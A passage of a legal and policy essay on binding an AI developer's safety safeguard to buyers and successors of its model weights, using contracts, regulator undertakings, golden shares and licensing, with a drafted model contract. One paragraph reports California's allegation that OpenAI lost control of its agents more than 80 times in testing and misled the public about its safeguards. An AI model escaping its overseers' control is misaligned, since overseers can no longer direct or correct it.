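The trust gives A the least and has the best reason to enforce A's promise. But compensation would be hard for the trust to claim, because it loses nothing itself when A breaks the promise. A contract with the trust would solve this problem if it also gave rights to the hospitals, which have losses they can prove.

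### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have replaced voluntary codes with a contract of this kind. For about two decades, they monitored their suppliers' factories themselves. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, says Gap spent much of 2011 discussing a binding agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh, then announced in October 2012 that it would keep monitoring on its own. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. About three weeks later, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013).

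The Accord ran for five years. An independent inspector decided what repairs each factory needed, and the brands had to:

- make their suppliers carry out those repairs by fixed deadlines
- agree prices that let the suppliers afford the work
- stop buying from suppliers that refused, after a warning
- pay for the inspections, up to $500,000 a year each

A committee with equal numbers of brand and union seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, heard disputes first. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which private judges decide the case, and enforce the result in the courts of the losing side's home country.

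Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used that procedure against two brands in July and October 2016. The unions accused the brands of letting repair deadlines pass and of failing to make the repairs affordable (Levine and Ambast, *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2020). The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear the claims (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, two months before the main hearing.

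The settlement terms kept the second brand's name secret. IndustriALL reported that the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,300 per factory, and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018) reported that the two brands had met all the settlement terms, including paying more than $2.3 million for repairs.

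The unions got money for factories they did not own and workers they did not employ, which is encouraging for a trust. But because both brands settled, the arbitrators never decided whether the unions had a right to that money. The first case took 17 months to settle, whereas A could copy its weights to B in an afternoon. Enforcement could also have been expensive, but the unions had help from lawyers who worked for free, according to IndustriALL.

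Poor drafting caused some of the delay. Levine and Ambast note that the arbitration clause gave no way to choose a presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, which they did. The next version of the Accord, in 2018, named the Permanent Court of Arbitration to administer disputes and The Hague as the legal seat.

The original Accord had no successor or affiliate clause. The International Accord (2023), its current replacement, makes each brand responsible for getting its buying agents to support the brand's obligations, whether or not the agents have signed. It also releases a brand from responsibility for a factory 18 months after the brand gives notice that it has stopped buying there. A should not copy that rule, because a model that A has sold and no longer uses can still do harm.

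Brands were willing to sign the contract. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports 40 brands at the first signing and 220 by July 2015, and International Accord now lists 300. But the first brands signed after a disaster, with unions ready to act as the counterparty. AI developers have had no equivalent disaster, and no organisation represents the people their models might injure.

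### Terms that follow the weights

Like the charter article, the contract should make the buyer's signature a condition of any transfer. B should sign with the trust, not only with A. If B promises only A that it will keep the safeguard, A can release B from that promise after the sale.

The document B signs is a joinder, a short agreement that adds a new party to an existing contract. A's existing affiliates should sign the contract itself. A and its owners should promise that any company they form later will sign a joinder before it trains or holds a model. A court would then not have to decide whether "affiliate" includes companies formed later, as a New York court had to in the Duke Ellington case.

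A consent right gives the trust time to check all this before a sale. A could keep the right narrow by letting the trust object only if the buyer has not signed or cannot operate the safeguard, and by treating 60 days' silence as consent.

The hospitals need a clause that names them and says they may enforce the promise. The factory workers who sued Wal-Mart had no such clause. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, similarly advises that local communities cannot directly enforce an investment contract's promises to protect them unless the contract names them as beneficiaries, and that a direct agreement with the community is better still. Under American law, the original parties can usually cancel an outsider's rights until the outsider has relied on them, sued, or accepted them at a party's request. The contract should therefore forbid cancellation without the hospitals' agreement.

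A and the trust could agree to amend or end a two-party contract at any time, even if it stated that they could not. An independent technical reviewer should therefore also sign as a party, so that A would need both the trust and the reviewer to agree before weakening the safeguard.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract for a different AI commitment, in which a developer would promise to donate part of any future profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The developer would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% on the next slice up to 1% of output, 20% on the slice up to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A developer with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion.

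The promise costs little if the developer makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060 and would then owe that sum every year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 was about $649 million. A could likewise sign before it has a buyer for its weights or knows how much the safeguard will delay its models.

A later technical report, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), also favours signing early. In its mathematical model of a race between developers, a well-chosen clause could leave every developer better off and guarantee full safety, as long as no developer had a clear lead. The model is too simple to predict what real companies would do, but it gives a reason to negotiate before anyone is far ahead.

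A developer that signs early may regret it. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. O'Keefe and colleagues shared this worry and thought careful drafting could close some loopholes but could not by itself stop a company determined to break its promise.

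The Windfall Clause is easier to protect against restructuring than A's clause. If a developer moves its profits to an affiliate, the contract can count the whole group's profits. If it sells its technology, the sale price is profit, and the developer owes a share of it. When A sells its weights, A receives the money but the danger moves to B, so A's clause is useful only if it binds whoever holds the weights.

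### Enforcing a promise when nobody can prove a loss

When one party breaks a contract, courts usually award the other enough money to put it where it would have been if the promise had been kept. If A drops the safeguard and no accident happens, the trust is no worse off and might recover a dollar. If an accident happens, the people it injures bear the loss, not the trust.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, explains that a developer can therefore either keep its promise and certainly pay, or break it and perhaps pay a smaller sum later. For A, keeping the promise costs $300 million, while breaking it carries a small chance of owing a small amount.

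**Court orders.** A court may order a party to perform if money would be an inadequate remedy. Judges would hesitate to supervise A's safety testing for years, but they can easily forbid A to hand over files until B has signed. The contract should therefore prohibit transfers before B signs, as well as requiring the safeguard. It should also state that money would be inadequate, which Delaware judges often accept. English courts will not order a party to break a contract with someone who dealt in good faith, so the trust should make sure likely buyers know about the clause before they make an offer.

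**Agreed damages.** The parties can fix the sum in advance. If the trust had an 80% chance of collecting, the sum would have to exceed $375 million to outweigh A's saving. But the rule against penalties limits what the parties can agree. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the injured party's loss, so the parties cannot justify $400 million by pointing to what A would gain. English courts ask whether the sum is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept, so an interest in safety could more easily justify a large sum there. In either country, the sum is easier to defend if the counterparty would suffer real losses. If the hospitals that built a $500 million records system around A's model estimated that moving to another model would cost them $400 million, that estimate would support an agreed sum of the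 same amount, payable to them.

A could put the $400 million in escrow with a neutral third party, so that nobody has to chase A for payment. A could still sue under the rule against penalties to get an excessive deposit back. Escrow would cost A $24 million a year if the deposit earned 4% and A could have earned 10% by investing the money in its business. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the trust presents the agreed documents, would cost $4 million a year if the bank charged 1%.

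**Arbitration.** Arbitrators can have technical knowledge that most judges lack, and courts in most countries will enforce their awards. But arbitrators generally have no power over anyone who has not agreed to arbitrate, so they could not stop B from using the weights if B had bought them without signing an arbitration agreement. The trust should keep its right to go to court for urgent orders. Some disputes, such as whether a replacement safeguard is as good as the original, need an expert more than a lawyer. The law student's analysis notes that English courts rarely overturn an expert's decision if the parties agreed to accept it, but that developers would push for experts who doubt that AI will advance quickly. A and the trust should choose the expert when they sign the contract, before either knows which decision it will want.

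### Agreements with shareholders in Delaware

The trust's veto would hand board decisions to an outsider, which may conflict with section 141(a) of the Delaware corporation statute. That section puts the board in charge of the company. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder because they conflicted with that section. Hiatt (2025) explains that such agreements are popular because they let a favoured shareholder keep control after its share of the votes shrinks.

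Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the state's General Corporation Law. The section lets a corporation agree by contract with a current or prospective shareholder not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's consent. The board sets the minimum that the shareholder must give in return. If the trust bought one share in A, A's board could grant it a veto over transfers without the shareholder vote that a charter amendment would require.

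However, a term is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with A's charter or would be illegal if it were in the charter. The section does not specify whether this covers a conflict created by a later charter amendment. A might try to defeat the veto by amending its charter to let the board sell weights to anyone, so the contract should forbid A's board from proposing such an amendment. Putting the same veto in the charter would be safer.

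The old law still matters for contracts the section doesn't cover, such as one with a trust that owns no shares. In a second 2024 case, about the software company N-able, the Court of Chancery held many similar terms invalid. The court noted that the new law could change the result for only some of them.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision on January 20, 2026, but only because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The shareholder had waited nearly ten years, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. The delay mattered because the court treated the terms as voidable, not void. The test for this is whether the company had any lawful way to achieve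 the same result (O'Connell and Lagoumis, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, 2026). A contract with a trust that owned no shares might therefore survive if nobody challenged it for years, but A should not rely on that when giving the trust one share would bring the contract within section 122(18).

### Contracts between competing developers

If A and its rivals had all promised each other to keep the safeguard, the rivals would watch A closely. But the promise would also be an agreement among competitors to delay their products. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private claimants can recover three times their losses.

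A good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed not to release models before a certain date would face the same objection. An agreement to run a particular test before release is easier to defend, since each developer could still compete on speed and price. A joint refusal to sell weights to anyone who has not signed is riskier, because B could call it a boycott.

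Each developer would be safer signing its own contract with the trust, without discussing its plans with the others. Even then, a court might infer a common agreement if each contract took effect only once the others had signed. Developers can describe their plan to the Justice Department beforehand and ask whether it would object, but the answer may take months.

### A contract for Company A

Suppose the trust buys one share in A and then signs this contract with A, A's owners, A's existing affiliates and a technical reviewer. "Company Party" means A or any other company that signs the contract or a joinder.

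1. Until December 31, 2032, each Company Party shall apply the Safeguard to every Covered Model that it runs or releases.
2. No Owner or Company Party shall sell, license, copy or otherwise transfer the weights of a Covered Model to anyone who has not first signed a joinder with the Trust. No Company Party shall merge or come under new control unless the acquirer has first signed one. An acquirer's joinder applies only to the Covered Models it acquires and to models derived from them.
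3. No Owner or Company Party shall form, fund or control a company that trains or holds a Covered Model unless that company has first signed a joinder.
4. A shall give the Trust 60 days' notice of any transaction under paragraphs 2 and 3. The Trust may object only if a joinder is missing or the recipient cannot operate the Safeguard.
5. The parties may amend, waive or end this contract only if the Trust and the Reviewer both agree in writing.
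6. Each hospital listed in the schedule may enforce paragraphs 1 and 2 if the Trust has not acted within ten days of a request. The parties may not remove this right without the hospital's consent.
7. The Trust may ask a court to stop any transfer that would breach paragraph 2. If the transfer has already happened, A shall pay the hospitals $400 million, their estimated cost of moving to another model. A shall maintain a letter of credit for that sum.
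8. A named arbitration institution shall appoint the arbitrators for all other disputes, including an emergency arbitrator if a party requests one. The arbitrators shall publish their awards.
9. "Covered Model" means any model that A, or another company its Owners control, trains with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any model derived from it. "Safeguard" means the measure described in A's safety policy of January 1, 2027, or a replacement that the Trust and the Reviewer have approved.

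If B signs a joinder before it buys the weights, the trust can enforce the safeguard against B directly. If A sells secretly, the bank owes the hospitals $400 million once the trust presents the required documents. The trust may also be able to sue B for interference if B knew about the contract. B can still hire A's researchers, as it could under the charter, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from moving.

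If A merges into D, D takes on A's obligations by statute. In a reverse triangular merger, D does not, so paragraph 2 requires D to sign before the merger. D's commitment is limited because a broader affiliate clause would cover every model D's group already had as soon as D bought A, and few large AI companies would accept that. This concession means the trust has to let D train unrelated models without the safeguard.

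C is easier to deal with here than under the charter, because A's owners have signed. If they set up C without a joinder, a court can order them to get one, which they can do because they control C. This works only if A has a few controlling owners. A listed company can't collect signatures from thousands of shareholders, though its founders or a parent company could sign.

A can still delete the clause from its safety policy, but the contract stays in force. If A decides that "affiliates" never included companies like C, the arbitrators can overrule it.

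This would have drawbacks for A. B might offer up to $300 million less for weights that come with the safeguard. Bank fees of $4 million a year would total $24 million over six years, and the bank might want A to pledge assets as security. If the trust and the reviewer together needed $6 million a year, they would cost another $36 million over the same period. As under the charter, A might also wait weeks for permission to replace an obsolete safeguard.

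The trust's main risk is that A goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can ask the court for permission to abandon a contract that both sides still have to perform, which would leave the trust and the hospitals with claims for money alongside A's other creditors. The court might also let A sell its weights to the highest bidder without requiring the buyer to sign a joinder. The bank would still owe the $400 million under the letter of credit, whether or not A could pay.

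## Giving the commitment to a government as a condition of approval

Company A could also make its promise to a government. A company that wants to merge, restructure or take money from a foreign investor may need a regulator's approval, or at least a decision not to object. In return, the regulator can ask for undertakings, which are enforceable promises. This exchange supplies the consideration that a safety policy lacks, and the regulator can delay the deal until everyone who should be bound has signed.

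The regulator's bargaining power is greatest just before the deal closes. If A needed approval for a $5 billion investment, it might well accept a safeguard that cost $300 million. Once A has the money, the regulator has only the rights it wrote into the agreement.

### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI made a bargain of this kind when it restructured in 2025. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware supervise charities, and either could have sued to stop the plan. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had also made about half of a planned $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring, so a long dispute would have been expensive. In a May letter, OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had decided, after talks with both offices, to keep the nonprofit in control (OpenAI, 2025).

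On October 27, 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General. The state promised not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given it accurate and complete information. OpenAI agreed to a long list of terms, including these:

- The foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the business, a change to the business's mission, or a cut in the foundation's own rights. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count.
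- The business needs the foundation's written approval for any sale of material assets.
- The business and the foundation must sign a contract that gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

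OpenAI needs the Attorney General's agreement to withdraw from the memorandum, whereas its chief executive can approve a change to the Preparedness Framework. Unlike the framework, the memorandum also has a counterparty, an exchange and a named court.

OpenAI might still dispute how much it promised. The memorandum calls its terms "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact, so OpenAI could argue that it was only describing its plans. The state has the stronger argument, because the list begins "It is therefore agreed" and most of the terms set out what OpenAI "will" do.

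### Consent rights instead of successor wording

The memorandum has no clause binding OpenAI's successors and assigns. It uses the word "successor" only for a committee that might replace the safety committee, and it states that its terms apply only to the parties.

Suppose OpenAI wanted to sell B the weights of its best model. B would owe California nothing, even under a successor clause, because B never signed the memorandum. But OpenAI would probably need the foundation's approval for the sale, and the foundation could refuse until B signed an agreement to keep the safeguards. The holder of a consent right can therefore demand the buyer's signature, without which a successor clause does not bind the buyer.

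California has less power over such a sale than the foundation does. The Attorney General must be notified of a change of control and then has 21 days to object or go to court, but cannot veto it. The memorandum's notice paragraph also leaves out asset sales. If OpenAI sold valuable weights without changing who controlled the business, the foundation would have to approve the sale, but that paragraph would not require it to notify the state. A drafter copying the memorandum should add "any transfer of model weights" to the list of events that require notice.

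The memorandum deals with affiliates better than A's policy does. The safety committee oversees development at OpenAI's "controlled affiliates", so OpenAI could not avoid that oversight by having a new subsidiary train the next model. This works because the foundation controls the whole group. However, only the foundation and the state are parties to the memorandum. The foundation has in effect promised how the business will behave, and it can keep that promise only while it controls the business.

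Under the memorandum, the foundation keeps its power to appoint directors and its right to approve asset sales only while it holds its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice, but the memorandum does not define the term. The foundation's directors would also have to justify the decision under charity law. The foundation's right to dismiss the business's directors is also not exclusive, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025.

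The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The Attorney General could ask the court to order OpenAI to comply but would struggle to claim compensation, because the state would rarely lose money from one. If A had signed the same terms and released its model before a judge could act, it might keep most of the $300 million it saved.

Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments. Its Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, made them a condition of her Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice announced on October 28, 2025. OpenAI must also give her advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Because two governments are involved, OpenAI would still be accountable to Delaware if a future Attorney General of California lost interest and agreed to end the memorandum.

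### OpenAI's first year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the two states. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, where it found no public sign of a breach. It rated three potentially noncompliant, one partly met and one uncertain, and could not yet judge the other two. The campaign considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, so its favourable ratings are more convincing than OpenAI's own would be.

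The best evidence that the agreements have had an effect is the Musk trial testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said that nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI much.

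However, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders cannot check what the right covers. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the Not For Private Gain campaign found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to a test in late June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The campaign therefore questioned whether the business was putting its mission before profit on safety matters, as its charter requires.

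OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding commitments. The memorandum gave it a year to find a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, the appointment of Paul Christiano on September 9 met that term about six weeks early. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI also owes an annual public report on progress towards its mission. It had not published one when Not For Private Gain completed its review, and anyone relying on the memorandum may want to check whether it has since.

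California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not for breaking the memorandum. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it had strengthened its safeguards.

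California could have brought this suit even if it had never signed the memorandum. The case may show how much an ordinary statute can do about a broken safety policy, but it may not test the memorandum.

The suit also casts doubt on the memorandum's information provisions. OpenAI agreed to make senior staff available to the Attorney General every quarter and to provide "timely information" about its operations. Yet the state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the complaint alleges that the company has since handed over little beyond public material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An agreement that listed the documents OpenAI had to produce, with a deadline for each, would have left less room for this dispute.

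### Takeover promises in Britain

The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, makes bidders distinguish a binding promise from a statement of intention. It tightened its rules after Kraft, an American food company, bought the chocolate maker Cadbury.

Cadbury had planned to close its Somerdale factory, near Bristol, and move the work to Poland. During its bid, Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. In February 2010, about a week after winning control, it announced that Somerdale would close, with the loss of about 400 jobs. The Panel accepted that Kraft had been sincere but criticised it for making the statement without reasonable grounds. The factory still closed.

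Since 2015, a bidder that wants to make a binding commitment has had to call it a post-offer undertaking. The bidder must state how long the undertaking lasts and word it so that an outsider can judge objectively whether the bidder has complied. The Panel can require an independent supervisor to monitor compliance and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking. A post-offer intention statement only has to be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it, but a bidder that changes its mind within a year must publicly explain why.

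Much of a typical safety policy would count as a statement of intention under these rules. A promise to maintain "appropriate safeguards" would be too vague for an undertaking, but a promise to run a named test before every release until the end of 2032 might be precise enough.

When SoftBank bought the chip designer ARM for about £24 billion in 2016, it gave undertakings to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double ARM's British workforce within five years. SoftBank made these promises itself as the buyer, and a safety policy cannot make a buyer do that.

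But SoftBank's undertakings lasted only five years. When SoftBank agreed to sell ARM to Nvidia in 2020, they had a year left, and Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of ARM, called on the government to obtain legally binding job guarantees from Nvidia. The sale collapsed in February 2022. The next month, six months after the undertakings had expired, ARM announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff. An AI model may stay dangerous for longer than five years, so a drafter should tie the end date to the model, for example to the day the last copy of its weights is deleted.

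The British rules would help if D bid for A and A were a British public company, but they would not apply if B bought only A's weights.

### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, usually without a claim on profits. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government the share.

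US Steel's charter now requires the President's consent before the company moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changes its name, moves jobs abroad or cuts the investment it promised. The charter gives the right to consent to Trump by name while he is President, and then to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. This settles who succeeds the holder of the veto, a point that drafters could overlook when the holder is a trust or a regulator.

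In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The administration warned that it would use its powers under the share, and the company dropped the plan. Nobody had to prove a financial loss or wait for a trial, which suggests that a veto can work faster than a right to compensation.

It also shows how a government might use a veto over A. The US government obtained the share to protect national security, then used it to keep a steel plant running in Illinois. Some people would consider domestic steelmaking a matter of national security, but the workers' jobs plainly mattered too. An official with a veto over A's mergers might care more about where A builds its next data centre than about whether it keeps its safeguard.

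### Orders that name successors

An agency can also obtain undertakings by settling a case. The agency gives up the chance of a larger penalty, and the company accepts a consent order, which has the force of law. The FTC commonly writes these orders to cover a company and its "successors and assigns", and requires the company to report mergers, sales and new subsidiaries that might affect its compliance. The order against N-Data, the patent owner that refused to honour the $1,000 licence, also allowed a transfer only to a buyer that agreed to be bound.

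In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order in which the federal labour board required a company and its "successors and assigns" to stop interfering with a union. The Court allowed the phrase but held that it did not by itself extend the order to a new owner. Whether a new owner was bound depended on the facts, such as whether it was helping the old owner evade the order.

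A later decision was more favourable to regulators. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), a company had unlawfully fired a driver and then sold its business. The Court upheld an order that made the buyer take him back, because the buyer had known about the case and carried on the same business. An official order can therefore sometimes bind a buyer that never agreed to it, which a private contract normally cannot do. B could argue that the rule is specific to labour law, and that buying files and hiring engineers is not the same as carrying on A's business.

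Twitter's FTC order lasted through a change of owner. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $150 million for breaking an earlier FTC order on privacy, and accepted a new one. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and merged it into a new company, X Corp., the following year. X Corp. asked a federal court to release it from the order, and the judge refused. The merger would have passed Twitter's obligations to X Corp. anyway, so the case does not show that successor wording alone would have bound it. But it does show that the new owner could not remove the obligation on its own, whereas D could delete A's policy.

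The FTC can seek just over $50,000 for each violation of an order, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation per day, skipping the safeguard for 90 days would cost A less than $5 million. But Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of an earlier order, which is more than 16 times what A would save.

The FTC needs a case against A before it can settle one. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that on October 14, 2026 the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. The demand makes an order against an AI developer more likely than it looked earlier in the year, although many investigations end without one. If the FTC does negotiate an order, that would be a good time to ask for a condition on the transfer of weights.

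### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to four layers of checks on their most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
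- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

These measures are sensible, and a company that adopted all four would find it harder to drop a safeguard secretly. But nobody can enforce the Accord as it stands. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

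The Accord also differs from OpenAI's memorandum in what the government gave in return. California agreed not to object to a transaction OpenAI needed to complete. The accounts of the Accord describe no approval that depended on signing it, so a company that breaks its word loses only goodwill. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

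Reports differ even on who signed. Mascellino lists Musk as signing for xAI, while The News International lists SpaceX, which owns xAI. The difference may not matter much for a promise that depends on goodwill, but in an enforceable agreement it could determine whether a SpaceX subsidiary that trained the next Grok model had to hire an auditor.

Mascellino also reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the Accord leaves open turning its measures into law. The standards could matter more if Congress turns those measures into law or if agencies put the standards into contracts.

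For now, a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face a deception case. But the Accord gives nobody the right to make a company hire one, and it does not require a buyer of the company's weights to hire one either. It is closer to the 2023 White House commitments than to an undertaking. Inflection's commitments did not transfer to Microsoft when its staff moved there.

A second document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Neither document would stop A from selling its weights to B.

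### The four events under an undertaking

A government can make the commitment a condition of approval only if A needs its approval for something. A has no nonprofit parent, so no charity regulator supervises it as California supervises OpenAI. If B is American, A may have to report a large sale of weights to the federal antitrust agencies, but they would review the sale's effect on competition, not on safety. A non-exclusive licence, like the one Inflection gave Microsoft, may not have to be reported.

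A foreign investment would give the government more leverage. If a foreign fund offered $5 billion for 5% of A and a board seat, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, could negotiate conditions for the deal and ask the President to block it. CFIUS's conditions are supposed to address security risks from the investment itself. A condition that keeps the weights away from the fund clearly qualifies, but one that requires testing A's models for misuse by Americans may not. The terms on US Steel's name and headquarters suggest that the government interprets this limit loosely when the companies are willing to accept the conditions.

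Suppose A and its owners sign an undertaking to keep the safeguard until 2032. They also agree that A will not transfer weights, merge or come under new control without CFIUS's consent, and that any company the owners set up to train models will sign too.

When B offers to buy the weights, CFIUS can withhold consent until B has signed an undertaking of its own. If A sells secretly, it can be fined as much as the value of the original transaction, here $5 billion, for breaking its agreement. Even a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine would cost A $500 million on average, more than the $300 million it saves. But actual penalties have been far smaller. The largest to date, which CFIUS announced in 2024, was $60 million, against the phone company T-Mobile for breaking an agreement connected with its merger with Sprint. At one chance in ten, a penalty of that size would cost A only $6 million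 on average. B would still have the weights and would not be bound by an undertaking, because it never signed one.

A merger with D also needs CFIUS's consent, whatever form the merger takes, so the government can insist that D sign while D still needs that consent.

C has to sign before it trains a model, because A's owners promised that it would. A golden share in A alone would not achieve this, since A's charter does not govern its sister companies. OpenAI's memorandum addresses the same problem by binding the foundation at the top of the group. A government should likewise get a signature from whoever controls the whole group, even if only one company in it has asked for approval.

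A could still delete the clause from its safety policy, but this would not affect the undertaking. Nor could A decide for itself that "affiliates" excluded C. However, the government could release A from the undertaking, and others might have no right to object.

### The risk of relying on a government

A government that held the only right to enforce the commitment could also agree to waive it. Its priorities may change within a few years, and A's models may outlast them. The official who negotiated a safeguard may leave, and the next one may consider it an obstacle to competing with China. The government might also want A to remove a safeguard. In February 2026 President Trump ordered an end to federal contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models.

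A government may also bargain for things that have little to do with safety. The first term in OpenAI's memorandum keeps the company's headquarters in California, and the introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the commitment to stay in the state alongside those on safety and charitable assets. Keeping a company in the state is a legitimate aim for a state official, but each extra demand uses some of the bargaining power that could have obtained a stated penalty or notice of asset sales. A government may also simply want money. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the federal government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences.

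The condition would have drawbacks for A too. B might pay up to $300 million less for the weights, as it would under a private contract, and might choose another seller if consent took months. A might have to pay for the government's experts, as the OpenAI Foundation must when California reviews a transaction. A would also give officials a reason to examine its future deals, which could worry investors more than the safeguard itself.

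CFIUS agreements are usually confidential, so the public may not be able to tell whether the undertaking is working. The hospital that depends on A's safeguard might never learn that the undertaking existed or that the government had waived it. A could reduce that risk by making the same promise to the independent trust in a separate, published contract. If the government then released A from the undertaking, A would still need the consent of the trust and the technical reviewer to drop the safeguard.

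## Putting the clause in a licence

CFIUS can hold up A's foreign investment only once. A licensing law would give a government power over A for as long as A works with frontier models, because A would need permission to do that work. A licence can also mean an owner's permission to use its property, such as a model's weights. A could attach terms to its weights today, but an operating licence for frontier AI would require a new law.

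### How an operating licence reaches a new owner

The United States already licenses nuclear power plants this way. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may build, acquire, possess, use or transfer a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A plant's buyer therefore needs a licence and must obey its conditions, even if none of the seller's contracts mentions successors.

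The rule also applies when the company is sold instead of the plant. Section 184 of the act forbids transferring a licence, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control", unless the NRC consents in writing. Under its regulations, the NRC consents if the new holder is qualified and the transfer complies with the law and the NRC's orders. Its staff check whether the new holder has the expertise and money to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. People whose interests the transfer may affect can ask for a hearing.

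A review usually takes six months to a year. In February 2021 the energy company Exelon applied to split off its power plants, including its reactors, into a new company called Constellation, and the NRC consented nine months later. The split needed consent even though Exelon's own shareholders received the shares in Constellation, so a restructuring with no outside buyer can need consent too.

A licence can also leave room for technical changes. NRC rules let a plant's operator make many changes without prior approval if the changes have no more than a minimal effect on the risk of an accident. A similar rule would let A replace an obsolete test without waiting for an official to approve it.

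### Proposals to license frontier AI

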